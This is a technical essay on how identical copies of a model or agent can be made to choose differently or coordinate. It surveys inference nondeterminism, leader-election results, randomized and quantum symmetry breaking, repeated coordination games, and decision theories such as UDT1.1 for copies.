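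Batching is also a poor substitute for a coin flip. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that it changed the chosen token on only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models, mostly where two tokens were nearly tied. These rare changes add up over a long answer. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, about 0.65% of steps changed and the average answer had 119 tokens. If the changes are independent, an answer of that length stays the same with probability $0.9935^{119}$, or about 46%. About 54% of answers should then differ, close to the 53.8% that did.

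A copy that must answer "heads" or "tails" in a single token gets only one such step, and batching can affect it only if the model gives the two almost equal probabilities. The Feynman experiment shows how much the length of the answer matters. Two of the 1,000 answers picked at random differ at the 103rd token only about 1.6% of the time, but they differ somewhere at least 92% of the time, since the most common complete answer occurred just 78 times.

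Copies of a model that reasons at length before answering have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Even at temperature zero, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when it used a common 16-bit number format. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

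The timing of requests can also affect whether copies give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that with most matrix-multiplication software, a request's position within a batch doesn't affect the result. Two copies that answer the same question in the same batch should therefore usually agree, while copies that answer at busy and quiet times may not, because their batches can differ in size. Different batch sizes don't always make their answers differ, though. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, and for texts of 512 tokens they found no effect at any batch size they tried.

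Operators can remove the effect if they accept slower processing. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to offer deterministic answers. Chu and colleagues reduced the slowdown by rechecking only the steps where the top two scores were close. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking about 19% of steps made every answer reproducible.

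An operator who wants copies to match has a reason to seek this reliability. In a game that rewards mismatching, it would remove one of the few things that could make the copies act differently. However, giving each copy its own random seed, or just its own number, would work far better than relying on rounding errors.

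## Do messages or repeated play help copies to differ?

The copies in the last section chose once and could not communicate. Copies with separate random sources can become almost certain to differ if they exchange messages or play repeatedly. Exact duplicates that also share their random draws are no more likely to differ, however long they talk or play.

### Deterministic copies that talk

Suppose two deterministic copies in the same state negotiate before playing the mismatching game. Copy 1 proposes "I take heads, you take tails", and Copy 2 sends the same words at the same moment, so the proposals clash. If their program makes each copy accept the other's proposal after a clash, both choose tails.

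Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that in certain networks, identical deterministic processors cannot elect exactly one leader, however many messages they exchange. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof for processors in a ring that have no IDs, run the same deterministic program and start in the same state. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs and updates its state.

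The proof shows by induction that all the processors are in the same state after every round. They start in the same state. Suppose they are still in the same state after round $k$. In round $k+1$ they all send the same messages, and since every place in the ring is like every other, they all receive the same messages. They then do the same calculation on the same information and finish in the same state. So if one of them declares itself leader, they all do so in the same round.

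The argument holds for messages of any length and any number of rounds, even if the processors know the size of the ring or can tell clockwise from anticlockwise. Two copies joined by a cable are the smallest case.

Real networks deliver messages at irregular times, which could separate the copies by luck. If Copy 1's proposal arrives first, Copy 2 may accept it before its own proposal reaches Copy 1. But a program can't count on this, because the messages might also arrive together, in which case the proof applies. Blanchard and Guerraoui show in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that adding time to the model still lets identical processes give themselves different IDs, given further assumptions that are weaker than an asymmetric network or independent random bits.

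### A copy's place in the network

The proof uses the ring only to ensure that every processor receives the same messages. Suppose instead that three copies are connected in a line. The middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the rule "lead if you have two neighbours" elects a leader immediately. If the leader can tell its two links apart, it can send "take option 2" over one and "take option 3" over the other. All three copies act differently without IDs or random numbers, because their positions in the network already differ.

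In a line of four processors, the two middle ones may stay alike, because each has an end processor on one side and a middle processor on the other.

The general test uses what Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, calls a processor's view, a tree of everything the processor would find by following every route through the network from its own position. Deterministic processors with identical views can stay alike forever. Kranakis reports that in a network of $N$ processors, two views that agree out to a distance of $N-1$ links agree at every distance. So if two processors share all they know with their neighbours for $N-1$ rounds and find no difference between their positions, more rounds won't reveal one.

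In Angluin's original model, two linked processors update their states together in a single step, which is stronger than exchanging ordinary messages (Chalopin and Métivier, 2010, *On the power of synchronization between two adjacent processes*). That step can give two linked copies different states even if their old states were the same, but only because the model assumes that something about the link decides which copy gets which state.

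With handshakes, processors can elect a leader in any fully connected network and in any ring with a prime number of processors. They can do neither with ordinary asynchronous messages. Even handshakes are not enough in a ring of four. If the processors are numbered 1 to 4 in order, 3 and 4 might shake hands whenever 1 and 2 do, and 4 and 1 might shake hands whenever 2 and 3 do. Opposite processors would then always be in the same state, so if one became leader, the one opposite would too.

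### Messages combined with random bits

In the discussion of Bunthut's two penny games, the commenter with a background in distributed computing described a protocol that nearly solves the mismatching game. Each copy draws $n$ random bits and sends them to the other. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller number takes heads and the other takes tails. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses a coin.

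Each bit of the second number matches the first with probability 1/2, so a tie has probability $2^{-n}$. Tied copies still differ half the time, so the overall chance of failure is $2^{-(n+1)}$.

| Random bits per copy | Chance of a tie | Chance that the copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 99.95% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 99.99995% |

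Copies succeed at most half the time if they make separate random draws without exchanging messages, and never if they exchange messages without random draws. Combining the two works because the draws make the copies different and each copy learns from the messages how it differs from the other. Both copies can then apply the same rule to the same pair of numbers.

The commenter offered this protocol in answer to Bunthut, who had claimed that a communication channel is useless to an exact duplicate. Bunthut argued that such a player could ask itself what it would send and know that the same message was coming back. This is correct for the copies in the original post, which are alike in every respect. If they share their random draws, they both send the same number and always tie. The commenter's protocol also works, but it assumes that each copy has its own coin. A copy can then find out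 what it would send by tossing its coin, but it learns nothing about the other copy's number.

Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* extends the idea to a ring of any known size. At first all $n$ processors are active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$, where $a$ is the number still active, and each candidate sends a token around the ring. Every processor counts the tokens to find the number of candidates. If there is only one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same processors repeat the phase.

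With two processors, exactly one becomes a candidate in half of the phases, so the process takes two phases on average. The average rises only to about 2.44 for very large rings. The algorithm could run forever, but the probability of this is zero.

The processors can do better by using the order in which the tokens pass as well as their number. Suppose every processor sends a token with probability $1/n$ and records when tokens go by. Their records contain the same circular pattern, but with different starting points. Unless the pattern repeats within the ring, the records all differ, and the processor whose record comes first in alphabetical order can become the leader. Electing a leader this way takes about 1.58 phases on average in a large ring.

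All of this assumes that the processors know the size of the ring. If they don't, an algorithm that stops with one leader in a ring of three can stop with two in a ring of six. This happens when each processor in the ring of six draws the same bits as the one opposite, because each then receives exactly the messages it would receive in a ring of three. Itai and Rodeh show that the processors can work out the size if they know that it is at least some number $N$ and less than $2N$.

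Chalopin and Godard (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Knowledge for Solving Election in Anonymous Networks with Shared Randomness*, call it a misconception that randomness is always enough to elect a leader. They also cover networks in which some processors share a random source. If the processors know the size of the network, one processor with its own source is enough for an election algorithm that never stops with a wrong answer. In a fully connected network, such an algorithm exists exactly when the sizes of the groups that share a source have no common divisor above 1.

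For example, suppose that five copies are all linked to one another, and that two of them share one source while the other three share another. Comparing their draws soon separates the pair from the trio. Each member of the pair then votes for the trio member on its lowest-numbered link. If the two votes go to different members, the third has none, and if they go to the same member, only that member has two. Either way, exactly one trio member has a different number of votes from the other two, and it can lead. With four copies in two such pairs, no method is guaranteed to pick a leader. Each member of a pair might receive one vote from the other pair, and the members of each pair would then remain alike.

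### Using the past as a label

Copies that play a game repeatedly don't need a separate channel, because their earlier choices can serve as messages. Suppose two copies with separate coins play the mismatching game round after round and see the results. In the first round they differ with probability 1/2. If they fail, they are back where they started, so the expected number of rounds $W$ until they first differ satisfies

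$$W = 1 + \tfrac12 W,$$

which gives $W = 2$.

From then on, one copy's history ends in heads and the other's in tails, so the rule "repeat your last choice" keeps them different forever. On average they lose one round, however long the game lasts, whereas copies that forget each round lose half the rounds. Exact duplicates with shared draws never develop different histories, because the induction proof applies to past choices as it does to any other message.

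Crawford and Haller analysed repeated games of this kind, in which the players have identical preferences, and showed how precedents can serve as focal points, meaning choices that stand out to everyone. Goyal and Janssen object that players must still interpret a precedent. Once two players have made different choices, they can keep differing if both repeat their last choice or if both swap choices every round. But if one repeats and the other swaps, they make the same choice in the next round, and they can't work out from the history which rule to follow. This is a difficulty for strangers, but copies run the same program and so follow the same rule.

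History can help more in the matching game if the players have no shared names for the options. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) gives the best play for any number of options. With three options, the players first choose at random. If they fail to match, only one option has not been chosen, so both choose it in the second round and are certain to match. The average wait is $\frac13 \times 1 + \frac23 \times 2 = \frac53$ rounds.

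| Unlabelled options | Best average wait to match | Rounds needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 5/3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5/2 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 7/3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8/3 | no guarantee |
| 7 | 19/7 | 4 |

With an odd number of options, the players can guarantee a match by always choosing among the options neither has tried. Each miss uses up two, so eventually only one is left. No method guarantees a match with an even number. With six or more options, a simpler method gives the shortest average wait. After the first miss, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to stay with their own first choice or switch to the other player's. This gives them a 50% chance of matching in each later round, so the average wait never exceeds three rounds.

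The mismatching game has no such guarantee, however many options there are. Players who miss in this game have chosen the same option, so their histories are still identical and nothing distinguishes them, whereas a miss in the matching game can make some option stand out because the players chose different ones. Two copies that keep choosing at random from $K$ options take $K/(K-1)$ rounds on average to differ, which is close to one round if $K$ is large, but they could draw the same option again in any round.

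People don't always find the best method. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) reports Blume and Gneezy's finding that many laboratory subjects played a three-option matching game optimally over two rounds, but most failed to do so with nine options. Some couldn't work out the best method, and others could but doubted that their partner would, a problem that copies wouldn't have.

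### When the players want different outcomes

So far the players have had a common payoff. Kuzmics and colleagues study players who must take different roles but prefer the same one:

| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1: low** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the repeated game, strategies are symmetric if both players use the same rule to turn histories into choices. Until they first choose differently, they must randomise with the same probabilities. After that, the rule can assign them any roles, provided that swapping their past choices would swap their roles.

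It matters a great deal what the rule promises. Suppose that whoever first gets the high role keeps it forever. Each player then has a strong reason to hold out for it. Let $h$ be the probability of choosing high, let a payoff in the next round be worth 99% of the same payoff now, and let $V$ be the expected payoff, expressed as a steady amount per round. In an equilibrium with the same $h$ every round, both choices must be equally good, so

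$$V = 2(1-h) + 0.99\,hV = h + 0.99\,(1-h)V.$$

The solution is $h \approx 0.99$ and $V \approx 1$. The players collide for about 50 rounds on average before they first differ, and each has an expected payoff no higher than if it had accepted the low role from the start. More patient players do no better, because they also hold out for longer.

If the rule instead makes them take turns after they first differ, both roles are worth about 1.5 per round. Neither player has much reason to hold out, so both randomise almost evenly and differ after about two rounds. Bhaskar showed in 2000 that the best symmetric equilibrium of such two-player games treats the players equally once they differ. Kuzmics and colleagues extend the idea to more players and measure what players lose through inequality in a game where the high role gets 1 and the low role gets 0. In that game, even very patient players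 have no symmetric equilibrium in which either role, judged from the start, is worth more than 3/4.

Letting players talk first has the same problem. Kuzmics and colleagues describe a 1987 model by Farrell in which two players exchange rounds of non-binding messages before playing a game like this once. Both tend to claim the high role, so no fixed number of rounds guarantees that they coordinate.

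A programmer who cared only about the copies' average payoff wouldn't need them to take turns. The rule "toss a fair coin until you differ, then keep your role" is just as good on average. It isn't an equilibrium, though, because a copy that cared only about its own payoff could do better by choosing high every time.

Strict alternation slightly favours whoever goes first, since earlier payoffs are worth more. Kuzmics and colleagues show that for very patient players the fairest order gives each turn to whoever has received less so far. The first player's payoffs then begin high, low, low, high, low, high, high, low, and never repeat in a cycle. The subjects in their experiment, Caltech undergraduates, preferred simple alternation. After two players first chose differently, they coordinated in 93% of later rounds. For groups of three, the figure was 34% when they saw only their own payoffs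 and 68% when they could also see one another's choices.

### Entangled copies

With ordinary random bits, there is always some chance that the copies draw the same values, so no classical method can guarantee a difference within a fixed time. Quantum mechanics removes this limit. Suppose two copies each hold one qubit of a pair in the entangled state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\bigl(|01\rangle + |10\rangle\bigr).$$

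Each copy measures its own qubit and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results are always opposite. If both copies play heads on 0 and tails on 1, they therefore win the mismatching game every time, without messages. A traffic light also gives drivers opposite signals, but someone has to wire its two sides differently. By contrast, exchanging the two qubits leaves their state unchanged, so nothing distinguishes the copies until they measure.

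D'Hondt and Panangaden (2014), in *Leader Election and Distributed Consensus with Quantum Resources*, generalise this to $n$ processors that each hold one qubit and can exchange only classical messages. To be certain of electing a leader, the processors need to share an entangled state called a W-state, which guarantees that exactly one of them measures 1. To be certain of agreeing on a random bit, they need a different kind of entanglement, the GHZ-state, which guarantees that they all get the same result.

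An outside party can supply these entangled qubits, or processors with quantum links can create the entanglement themselves. Tani, Kobayashi and Matsumoto (2007), in *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem*, give two methods that always elect exactly one leader within a fixed time. Classical processors can't do this in a ring, even with unlimited computing power and unlimited shared random strings.

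With two copies, the simpler method works as follows. Each copy prepares a qubit in an equal mixture of 0 and 1. Together they test whether the qubits are the same or different, without revealing either value. If the answer is "different", the qubits are now in the state above, and measuring them settles the matter. If the answer is "same", the state is $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)$, and measuring would give equal results. Both copies therefore first apply the same operation to their own qubits, such as

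$$|0\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\bigl(|0\rangle+|1\rangle\bigr), \qquad |1\rangle \to \tfrac{i}{\sqrt2}\bigl(|0\rangle-|1\rangle\bigr).$$

The $|00\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$ terms cancel, leaving the state whose measurement results are always opposite. Two classical bits that always match cannot be made always opposite this way, because making the same change to both leaves them matching, or leaves some chance that they match if the change is random.

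With $n$ parties, Tani and colleagues repeat a similar procedure $n-1$ times, eliminating contenders until one remains. The parties must know $n$ or an upper bound on it. The model also assumes noiseless links and perfectly precise operations, so they describe the method as fully theoretical and expect that classical random bits would suffice in many practical situations. The number of rounds in their simpler method grows with $n^2$, while a later algorithm in *Computing on Anonymous Quantum Network* (2010) needs a number proportional to $n$.

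## How should an agent reason when its copies are choosing too?

A programmer who knows that a team will consist of copies can compare the possible policies from outside and install the best one. An agent choosing for itself has a harder problem, because it must decide what its choice implies, if anything, about the choices of its copies. Decision theorists disagree about this even in the simplest case.

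### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins in 1969. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gave the dilemma a simple form. Two people in separate rooms each see \$1,000 in a transparent box and can take it or leave it. Each receives a million if the other leaves the thousand.

| | Player 2 leaves it | Player 2 takes it |
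|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves it** | \$1,000,000 each | \$0 and \$1,001,000 |
| **Player 1 takes it** | \$1,001,000 and \$0 | \$1,000 each |

Suppose Player 2 is a replica of Player 1. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an option by what it would cause. Taking the thousand doesn't affect the replica's choice, and it makes Player 1 \$1,000 richer whatever the replica does, so Player 1 should take it. Lewis accepted this conclusion no matter how similar the players are or how certain they are that they will choose alike.

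According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an option by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent chooses it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the replica leaves the thousand if Player 1 does, and $\beta$ the probability that it takes the thousand if Player 1 does. Leaving it is better on average if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\alpha > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-\beta),$$

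which means that the average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must exceed 0.5005. A replica that predicts Player 1 only slightly better than a coin toss is good enough. The threshold is so low because a million is so much more than a thousand. With Hofstadter's payoffs (\$3 each for cooperating, \$1 each for defecting, \$5 and nothing otherwise), the two must choose alike more than 5/7 of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent yields \$2.70 on average and defecting yields \$1.40.

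Very little of this depends on what the replica is made of, because the evidential reasoner cares only about how reliably the replica's choice correlates with the original's. Lewis allows an atom-for-atom duplicate, but also a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. He adds that two partners could be alike because they share the same sorts of irrationality.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that many decision theorists side with Lewis, but argues that the designer of an agent that will face its own copy should not make it follow causal decision theory. Both sides could be right, because what an agent should do in the room is a different question from what its designer should have built, and the designer's choice does affect both copies. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) rejects this division and proposes a third theory, in which the agent chooses as though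 it were setting the output of the computation that it and its twin both run. Two choices that depend on the same computation are logically correlated, even though neither causes the other. Under this theory, as under evidential decision theory, twins should cooperate.

The penny games divide the causal and evidential theories differently. In the matching game, a causal reasoner who expects its copy to choose heads will choose heads, and so will the copy, so the expectation comes true. In the mismatching game, a causal reasoner who expects heads will choose tails, and so will the copy, so the expectation is wrong. The only stable expectation is that the copy is equally likely to choose either, which gives the causal reasoner no reason to prefer either option. An evidential reasoner can see that any definite choice loses, and will toss a coin if it has one of its own.

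### Copies that do not know which copy they are

Wei Dai worked on a related case in a message to a mailing list, *SSA and game theory* (2002). Two copies of one person, A and B, must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The prizes all go to the original person:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | good TV and stereo | two good TVs |
| **A chooses 2** | worse TV and stereo | worse TV and good TV |

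If this person can have only one item, they prefer the good TV to the worse TV, and the worse TV to the stereo. But they would rather have the good TV and the stereo than both TVs.

Dai had earlier thought that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gave the wrong answer here. Under SSA, one should reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers, here A or B with equal probability. Option 1 then seems to win either a good TV or a stereo, and option 2 either a worse TV or a good one. Option 2 looks better because the person prefers the worse TV to the stereo. If both copies reason this way, the person ends up with two TVs.

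The mistake, Dai explains, was to leave out game theory. The other copy is choosing as well, and the value of one prize depends on the other. If a player expects the other copy to choose 1, then choosing 1 gives the good TV and the stereo for certain. Choosing 2 gives either the worse TV and the stereo or two good TVs, each with probability 1/2, and both are worse. So it is an equilibrium for both to choose option 1. (The message twice says "option 2" at this point, but its own calculations support option 1.)

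Both copies choosing option 2 may also be an equilibrium. Suppose a good TV and a stereo are worth 10 together, two good TVs 7, and a worse TV and a good one 6, which is what the copies get if both choose option 2. If the worse TV and the stereo are worth 4 together, a copy that switches alone expects 5.5, so neither has a reason to switch. If that pair is worth 8, a copy that switches alone expects 7.5, so it should switch. Dai answers that even when there are two equilibria, the copies can coordinate on the better one, in advance or implicitly.

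Dai's earlier remedy was for the player to consider itself both A and B. That gives the right answer about the TVs, but in the message Dai rejects it because of what it implies in an "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma". Two prisoners have forgotten which of them is A and which is B. They get one year each if both cooperate and five each if both defect, while a lone defector gets three months and the other prisoner ten years. A prisoner who identifies with both will cooperate. But one who expects the other to cooperate can cut their sentence from a year to three months by defecting, whichever prisoner they turn out to be. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and at the time Dai counted this against the remedy.

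The copies who choose the prizes share a payoff, whereas each prisoner cares only about their own sentence. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that identical players can be in either situation. Two nationalists can both believe "my country right or wrong" and want opposite things because they live in different countries. Similarly, two exact copies whose only wish is "everything to me!" disagree about which outcome is better.

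### Two numbered copies

By 2009 Dai had proposed the first version of updateless decision theory, later known as UDT1. It treats the agent as a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, consisting of all its memories and observations, and returns an output. The world may run $S$ in several places. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen, everywhere it cares about, if $S$ returned that output on input $X$. It then returns the output with the consequences it most prefers. The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't first discard the possible worlds in which it would have received some other input.

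UDT1 easily handles twins who receive the same input $X$. Both output $S(X)$, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and the agent cooperates. Dai then found a problem in which the inputs differ.

Omega, a powerful being that often appears in such puzzles, tells an agent that it has just been copied and that each copy has received a number, 1 or 2. The agent's number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets \$10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. This is the mismatching game with player numbers, and people find it easy, with 1 taking A and 2 taking B.

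The copy numbered 1 has to consider what choosing A would imply about $S(2)$, the other copy's choice. Dai considers both possibilities.

Suppose that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=A$. By symmetry, $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=B$. Then the copies choose alike whatever happens and get nothing, which cannot be right.

Suppose instead that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=B$. By symmetry, $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=A$. Both options then seem to win \$10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. They get nothing, and their belief that they would choose differently was false.

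Dai's repair, UDT1.1, changes the order of the steps. The agent puts its input aside and considers every possible map from inputs to outputs. Here there are four:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | \$0 |
| B | B | \$0 |
| A | B | \$10 |
| B | A | \$10 |

The agent chooses the best map, and only then looks up the output for the input it received. Two of the maps tie for best. If the agent breaks ties by taking the first on the list, both copies choose "1 takes A, 2 takes B". The copy with number 1 returns A, the other returns B, and both get \$10.

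UDT1.1 still leaves the copies with a tie to break, but the tie is now between maps from inputs to outputs. The copies need to choose the same map, and their shared code ensures that they do. In UDT1 the tie was between individual outputs, so breaking it the same way made the copies choose the same output and fail.

The repair takes a lot of computation if an agent applies it literally, because the agent must compare every map from inputs to options. With $k$ options and $n$ possible inputs there are $k^n$ maps, so an agent with two options and twenty possible inputs has more than a million to compare.

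### Does the first version really fail?

Readers of Dai's argument on LessWrong objected that receiving 1 and receiving 2 are not really symmetrical, so the phrase "by symmetry" proves nothing. The argument uses symmetry in two steps, and someone who rejects it can deny either one. It swaps the options when it infers "B implies B" from "A implies A", and it swaps the inputs when it claims that the second copy goes through the same reasoning as the first.

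One reader showed how UDT1 could succeed by denying the first. Suppose copy 1 believes copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 believes copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 does. Then copy 1 sees that A wins \$10 and B wins nothing, so it returns A. Copy 2 returns B by similar reasoning, and both beliefs are true. They resemble what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions that are true if the agents hold them.

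This shows that UDT1 can succeed, but the opposite beliefs, that copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A, would be just as self-confirming. UDT1 doesn't explain why both copies should have one pair of beliefs rather than the other, and a programmer who supplies a pair has already picked the winning map. Dai replied similarly to readers who explained how they would solve the problem. The right answer was easy to find, and the post had given a method, but Dai wanted to know whether an agent could find that answer by considering logical correlations alone.

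How strongly an agent's choice on one input is evidence about its choice on another can also depend on its physical makeup. The main case in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) concerns a woman, Beauty, who wakes in rooms of different colours and forgets earlier awakenings. Conitzer thinks her choice in a white room should normally affect what she expects herself to do in a black one, just as seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left leads us to expect her to be kind to people on her right. But the inference would be much weaker if a brain scan showed that entirely separate parts of Beauty's brain make her decisions in white rooms and in black rooms, and very strong if it showed that colour has no influence on the part that decides. Likewise, if two numbered copies run the same program, one copy's choice should be stronger evidence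 about the other's when the program ignores the number while it reasons than when it branches as soon as it reads the number.

Conitzer then shows that evidential reasoning across different inputs can lead to a sure loss of money. In a version with two people, the psychological twins White and Black share a bank account. With probability 1/2 both wake up. Otherwise only one does, and each is equally likely to be the one. Before the experiment they accept a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if only one wakes. Anyone who wakes may then buy a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if both woke.

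White, on waking, gives probability 2/3 to both being awake. As an evidential reasoner, she assumes that Black will do as she does. If both are awake and both buy, the account gains 18. If she is alone, it loses 24. The average is

$$\tfrac23\times 18-\tfrac13\times 24=4,$$

so she buys, and Black would do the same. But if both woke, the account has lost 20 on the first bet and gained 18 on the second. If only one woke, it has gained 22 and lost 24. Either way it is down by 2.

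White goes wrong by counting what Black gains when both are awake while ignoring what Black loses when she wakes alone, a case White has ruled out because she is awake herself. A causal reasoner avoids the loss because she leaves Black's bet out of the calculation, and White's own bet loses 2 on average. An agent using UDT1.1 avoids it by comparing policies before she sees the colour. Always buying the second bet yields $\frac12\times18-\frac12\times24=-3$ on average, buying it only as White yields −1.5, and never buying it yields 0. So UDT1.1 extends evidential reasoning from one input to another and also counts the cases that the agent's own input rules out.

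### Agents with different code

Dai described the repair as straightforward for agents with the same source code and preferences. Without shared code, it can fail even if the agents have the same preferences. A reader imagined Omega labeling the agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Two agents with different programs might both see that "first label takes A, second label takes B" wins, yet disagree about which label comes first.

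The readers disagreed about which suit comes first. One thought spades conventionally come before clubs, as in lists of suits from bridge. Another would have used alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. Someone counted search results and found 4,090 for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 for the reverse. If two agents each chose an order independently in those proportions, they would match, and so win, only about 51% of the time. The numbers 1 and 2 have a much more obvious order, but it is obvious because of the culture of whoever wrote the programs.

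Agents that can read each other's code or exchange messages can solve this easily, and so can agents whose designers agreed on an order. The problem is harder for agents with different preferences. Dai suspected that logical correlation might not be enough to lead them to a "good and fair" outcome, since it had not been enough for two copies with the same goal. Comparing maps helped the copies because both ranked the maps the same way. An agent that wants 1 to do well and an agent that wants 2 to do well can have the same list of maps and still disagree about which is best.

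### Optimal policies as equilibria

In TV-and-stereo games, Dai asked whether one copy would want to depart from a plan, while UDT1.1 selects the best plan. Jessica Taylor connected the two approaches in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. CDT is causal decision theory. SIA, the self-indication assumption, here means that an agent should give each position it might be in a probability proportional to how often it expects to be there.

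Taylor considers an agent that acts repeatedly but remembers nothing, so each action can depend only on the current observation. Copies in different rooms fit this description as well as one forgetful agent does. Suppose the agent follows some policy, and consider a small change after observation $o$, which moves probability $\epsilon$ from action $b$ to action $a$. To a first approximation, its expected payoff changes by

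$$\epsilon\sum_{s}F(s)\,\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\bigr],$$

where the sum covers the situations $s$ in which the agent observes $o$, $F(s)$ is the expected number of times it will be in $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected payoff if it takes $a$ there once and otherwise keeps to the policy.

The sum is also proportional to what a causal reasoner with SIA probabilities would expect to gain by switching from $b$ to $a$ just once. If this gain is positive, a small change to the whole policy would also raise the payoff, so the policy wasn't optimal. Under an optimal policy, therefore, no instance of the agent has a reason to deviate alone, as Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved for forgetful agents.

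In Dai's numbered game too, an equilibrium need not be the best the copies can do. If both toss coins, neither can gain by switching alone, but they average only \$5 each.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a fuller picture by adding evidential reasoning. One of their examples distinguishes three kinds of reasoner. The agent first chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again without remembering the first. Choosing R leads to a different choice, X or Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, and R followed immediately by Y pays 1. Everything else pays nothing. If $l$, $r$, $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, the agent expects

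$$5lrx+ry.$$

The best policy is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X, which yields 5/4. Whether the agent finds its way there from a worse policy depends on what it supposes a change of mind would alter:

| What a change would alter | "C, and X if asked" (0) | "R, then Y" (1) | "L or R at random, then X" (5/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This choice only (causal) | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
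| Every choice on this observation (evidential) | changes it | keeps it | keeps it |
| The whole policy | changes it | changes it | keeps it |

An agent that always chooses C can't reach the payoff of 5 by changing one choice, because that payoff requires choosing L once and R once. A causal reasoner therefore keeps choosing C and gets 0. An evidential reasoner supposes that a new way of choosing would apply both times, so it switches to mixing L and R. But if its policy is "R, then Y", mixing helps only if it also switches to X, and vice versa. It makes these two choices after different observations, so the evidential reasoner keeps its policy and gets 1. An agent that compares whole policies makes both changes together.

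Tewolde and colleagues show that this order holds generally if each theory uses suitable probabilities for the agent's position. Every optimal policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. They also show that the policies that pass the evidential test are exactly the Nash equilibria of a common-payoff game with one player for each possible observation. In Dai's problem, the players would be "the copy that sees 1" and "the copy that sees 2".

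### Does UDT1.1 select an equilibrium?

If the best policies are among the equilibria, it seems natural to describe UDT1.1 as a way of selecting a good one. One LessWrong contributor held that UDT1.1 does select equilibria, at least in Taylor's framework, but another disagreed, holding that it makes more equilibria reachable, and gave two games to show the difference.

In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons numbered 1 and 2. Each wins \$100 if both press 1, \$200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two pure equilibria, but UDT1 is enough to select the better one, because both players receive the same input and each can reason "if everyone with my input presses 2, we get \$200".

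In the other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win \$500 if both obey, \$100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium. But suppose UDT1 can rely only on what it can prove. A player told to press 1 would like to prove that if everyone told to press 1 obeys, the payoff is \$500. It can't, because the statement doesn't cover the case where the other player was told to press 2. UDT1.1 can prove that the map "obey whatever the instruction" yields \$500, because that map covers both cases.

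The first contributor was not convinced that UDT1 would fail here, since an agent should obey unless it thinks that obeying makes its counterpart less likely to obey, and it has no obvious reason to think so. The disagreement turned out to depend on whether UDT1 is limited to proofs, in which case it gets stuck. If it can have plausible but unproved beliefs about how the two choices are related, it may well obey, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will have those beliefs.

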